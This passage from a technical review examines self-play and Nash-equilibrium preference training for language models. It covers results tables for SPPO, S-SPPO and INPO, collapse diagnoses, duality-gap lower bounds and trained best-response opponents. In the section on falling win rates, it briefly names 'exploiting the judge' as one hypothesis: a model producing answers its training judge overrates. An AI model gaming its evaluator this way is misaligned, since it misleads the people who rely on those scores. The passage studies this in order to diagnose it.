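| GPT-4o's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
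| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The full method looks 6 to 9 points better with the length correction, but three of the four variants do about as well without the correction. The full method also produced the longest answers, so its apparent benefit depends heavily on the correction. The evidence for reusing old pairs is somewhat stronger. The variant that didn't reuse them started from a different checkpoint, and it scored lower than a matched run by 9.9 points with the correction and 3.5 without.

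The amount of training data had surprisingly little effect on the length-controlled win rate. Sampling one answer per prompt instead of seven cut the training pairs from about 69,000 to 6,700, but the win rate stayed within a range of 2.1 points. Raising the required score margin from one point to five cut the pairs from about 149,000 to 1,800, and the win rate stayed within a range of 2.4 points.

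All these results come from single runs, and one discrepancy suggests how much runs can vary. The margin experiments, which used separate training code, reached 37.7% with the standard margin of two points, while the full method in the table reached 43.9%. This unexplained six-point difference is about as large as several of the effects in the table.

**Departures from the theory.** Besides treating a wide score margin as a certain win, the practical method differs from the theory in several ways:

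- GPT-4o scored all six answers in one query, always with its own answer last, so any bias about position consistently affected that answer.
- GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores or numbered them inconsistently, and the affected prompts then contributed no training pairs.
- The samples came from the model at the start of each round, so they became less representative as training changed it.
- Tsai and colleagues never evaluated the mixture of the run's models, to which the convergence guarantee applies.

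A mixture of three models would have been easy to store and test. But the earlier bound for the average policy guarantees nothing after three rounds, even against an opponent that picks the best of 1,000 samples. The study also did not test whether the method handles cyclic preferences.

### When the judge separates equivalent answers

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPPO can degenerate when the judge confidently prefers one of two nearly identical answers. PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter judge used with SPPO, often does this. Training then pushes the probabilities of the two answers far apart for no good reason, and this noise can outweigh the useful signal.

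Their method, S-SPPO, measures the similarity S of two answers with a separate text-embedding model and moves the estimated win rate toward 50%:

P_new = ½ + (1 − S) · (P̂ − ½)

For example, a similarity of 0.9 reduces an estimated win rate of 95% to 54.5%. With SPPO's η of 1000, the target for the winner's probability is then e^45 times its current value instead of e^450 times. The method also pushes apart the model's internal representations of the winner and the loser.

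If the similarity correction applies to every pair of responses, it multiplies each entry of the payoff matrix by 1 − S, where S is the pair's similarity. The game remains symmetric and zero-sum, and a Condorcet winner remains one unless a similarity of exactly 1 turns a win into a tie. But a mixed equilibrium can change. In the three-response game, if a and c have a similarity of 0.5 and the other pairs have a similarity of 0, the equilibrium probability of b falls from 27% to 16%. The correction can also suppress a correct verdict, because two solutions to an arithmetic problem may be almost identical except for the final answer.

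Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds. One of their tests, MT-Bench, scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Method and test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| SPPO, Arena-Hard | 31.0% | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| SPPO, MT-Bench | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| S-SPPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 31.3% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
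| S-SPPO, Arena-Hard | 30.0% | 30.6% | 31.5% |
| S-SPPO, MT-Bench | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |

SPPO's decline on Arena-Hard, described as a "severe performance collapse", was 1.2 points on a test with 500 prompts, which could be sampling error. On Mistral-7B, SPPO improved on all three tests. Nearly identical pairs in the training data are a plausible explanation for the decline, and S-SPPO did better by the third round, but the evidence that SPPO degenerates is weak. A more direct test would remove only those pairs from SPPO's training data and see whether the decline disappears.

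### Why did the win rate fall?

Suppose a model's win rate against some fixed rivals rises for several rounds and then falls. At least four things could have happened:

- **Cycling:** the model is moving around the equilibrium because the judge's preferences are cyclic.
- **Exploiting the judge:** the model has learned to produce answers that the training judge overrates, and another evaluator notices.
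- **Length growth:** longer answers helped at first but have become too long.
- **Drift:** noise or overly large steps are changing the model in ways that no longer improve it.

The model might have moved closer to equilibrium despite the fall. In the three-response game, a policy that always answers c wins 90% of the time against one that always answers b, while the equilibrium policy wins only 50%. A model moving from c to the equilibrium would therefore win much less often against this rival, even though its duality gap would fall from 0.6 to zero.

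Comparing every pair of checkpoints in a run would help distinguish these explanations. The comparisons need both the training judge and a separate one.

| Explanation | Newest checkpoint against older ones, training judge | The same comparison, separate judge | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Beats recent ones but loses to some older ones | Similar, if the judges share the cycle | Old habits return, and a mixture of checkpoints is harder to beat than any one of them |
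| Exploiting the judge | Keeps winning | Starts to lose | People reject the answers that became more common |
| Length growth | Wins until its answers become too long | May do the same | The wins and losses largely disappear among answers of equal length |
| Drift | Ties or loses | Ties or loses | The model keeps moving away from the reference without improving, and smaller steps help |

Comparing all 153 pairs of 18 checkpoints on 805 prompts each would require about 123,000 comparisons from one judge. No table of such comparisons seems to exist for any of the runs described here.

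Short runs are unlikely to reveal cycling, since even in the three-response game one full cycle takes about 30 rounds of exact updates at η = 1. A network's steps may be larger or smaller, but steady improvement over three rounds, as in DNO, is little evidence that a method will eventually converge.

The collapse of iterative IPO and INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is easier to diagnose. For that experiment, Liu and colleagues' judge averaged the win probabilities of two Bradley-Terry reward models, to imitate disagreement among annotators. Let s be the lead of y over y′ according to the first model, and t its lead according to the second. Writing σ for the logistic function,

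P(y ≻ y′) = ½σ(s) + ½σ(t).

This is above one half exactly when σ(s) > 1 − σ(t) = σ(−t), which means s + t > 0. The judge therefore prefers whichever response has the higher total score, so its majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Apart from ties, every prompt has a Condorcet winner. Cyclic preferences between responses cannot have caused the collapse.

Exploiting the judge is not a good explanation either, because the win rates fell according to the same judge that supplied the training data. The remaining explanations are drift from overly large steps and overfitting to the prompts. The training set had six parts, so the seventh round was the first to reuse prompts. But Qwen2.5-7B reused its prompts without trouble, and smaller steps stabilized the Llama runs, which suggests that step size was at least part of the cause. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was less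 stable because it had already gone through extensive training of this kind. Comparing win rates on old and new prompts would show whether overfitting also contributed.

The 42-round run is harder to explain. Its judge compared answers directly, so the judge's preferences could have been cyclic. Liu and colleagues suggest that INPO had begun to converge or overfit, but the published win rates against seven fixed checkpoints are not enough to tell whether it had.

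### Why a few rivals give only a lower bound

The duality gap depends on the best possible opponent, so testing a rival gives only a lower bound on the gap. If a rival wins 56% of the time, the gap is at least 0.12, and if every tested rival loses, the bound is zero.

The table applies this to the runs above. The evaluator is the training judge in the COMAL rows and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model in the Nash Prox and online IPO rows.

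| Model | Strongest rival tested | Rival's win rate | Estimated lower bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, Llama-3-8B, 6 rounds | COMAL | 64.2% | 0.28 |
| COMAL, Llama-3-8B, 18 rounds | Iterative IPO | 39.8% | 0 |
| Online IPO, Gemma-3-4B | Nash Prox | 56.3% | 0.13 |
| Nash Prox, Gemma-3-4B | Online DPO | 46.6% | 0 |
| DNO, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 51.7% | 0.03 |
| DNO, Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 81.5% | 0.63 |
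| S-SPPO, Llama-3-8B, judged by GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 53.5% | 0.07 |
| S-SPPO, Llama-3-8B, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 47.8% | 0 |

The zeros for COMAL and Nash Prox show only that these models beat the few models they were tested against. The 0.03 for DNO on Llama is no larger than its standard error, so that model tied with GPT-4o. The bound also depends on the judge, as the last two rows show.

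A bound can be large even if the training algorithm worked. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Mistral 7B, and perhaps no network of Mistral's size could match it. Online IPO also aims for the equilibrium of the penalized game rather than the original one.

### Training an opponent for the finished model

Researchers who study poker and similar games often search directly for the best opponent against a finished player. They keep that player fixed and train another to beat it, as in the freezing test for GANs. This is easier than the original problem because the first player no longer changes.

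Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, show how much difference such an opponent can make. They trained an agent called Solly to play a small version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on the digits in everyone's hidden hands. The training algorithm came from DeepNash, the Stratego program mentioned earlier. Solly's results in the two-player game were:

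| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% |
| Expert human players | 100 | 48% |
| Opponent trained to beat Solly | 1,000 | 44% |

Tests against the two language models alone would have given a lower bound of zero. The trained opponent, a network with just three layers of 64 units, won 56% of the time, which raises the bound to 0.12. In the three-player version, Dewey and colleagues also tried an opponent with layers four times as wide. It did no better, but they still describe the result as a lower bound.

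To test their algorithm NashPG, Yu and colleagues calculated exactly how much the best opponent could win in four games with up to about 27 million distinct situations. In Liar's Dice, Battleship and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, they estimated this by training an opponent for 10,000 updates, compared with 250,000 for the player. If a similar ratio held for language models, the test would add only a few percent to the compute needed for a long training run.

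Ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough to train such an opponent for a language model. The developer should measure the result on new prompts and try several starting models, because one opponent may get stuck. For a method with a KL penalty, the test could apply the same penalty to both models and measure the gap in the game the method tries to solve.

The opponent may fail to win only because it was trained badly. The developer could check for this by training an opponent against a model known to be beatable. For example, the finished COMAL model beat the sixth-round INPO checkpoint 64% of the time, so an opponent trained against that checkpoint should do about as well.

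If the opponent wins, the developer should read its answers. Winning with gibberish shows a real weakness under the judge, but the remedy is a better judge.

No one appears to have published this test for a preference-trained language model. The closest result comes from Stackelberg learning, where the follower beat the model's first answers 60.5% of the time. But the follower sees each answer before replying, unlike an opponent in the preference game, so that figure does not bound the duality gap.

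### Solving the game on sampled responses

Another test takes less compute because it needs no training. For each prompt, the developer collects answers from the final model, earlier checkpoints and other models. The judge compares each answer with a sample of the final model's answers, and the one that wins most often becomes the rival's answer to that prompt. The rival can be stronger than any single checkpoint because its answers can come from different models.

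The developer has to measure the rival's win rate with new comparisons. Suppose 64 answers are all exactly as good as the final model's, and the judge compares each with ten of the model's answers. On average, the answer with the most wins will win about 85% of its comparisons, although its true win rate is 50%.

A developer can find the best rival without solving the whole game. If the judge also compares the collected answers with one another, the developer can find the equilibrium of the game restricted to those answers, as Best-of-Nash does. This would show how many prompts have a Condorcet winner among the answers and how many need a mixture, which directly tests whether cycles matter for this judge and these answers. The test would miss any strong answer that none of the models produced.

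The closest existing tool, NashEval, solves games between whole models. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, where they estimate the equilibrium over a fixed list of models separately for each kind of prompt. Their data are logs in which each user compared only a few models. Some comparisons are much more common than others, which can bias a simple estimate of the payoff matrix. NashEval corrects for this by giving more weight to kinds of comparison that were unlikely to appear in the logs.

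Applying NashEval to the checkpoints of a training run could reveal cycles on particular prompts that average win rates hide. But this would require comparisons between answers from different checkpoints, and most training logs contain only comparisons between answers from the same checkpoint. It would also provide no information about rivals outside the list of checkpoints.

The language models in these runs, apart from those used for comparison, have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have reported using an equilibrium method, or measuring the duality gap, for a production model.
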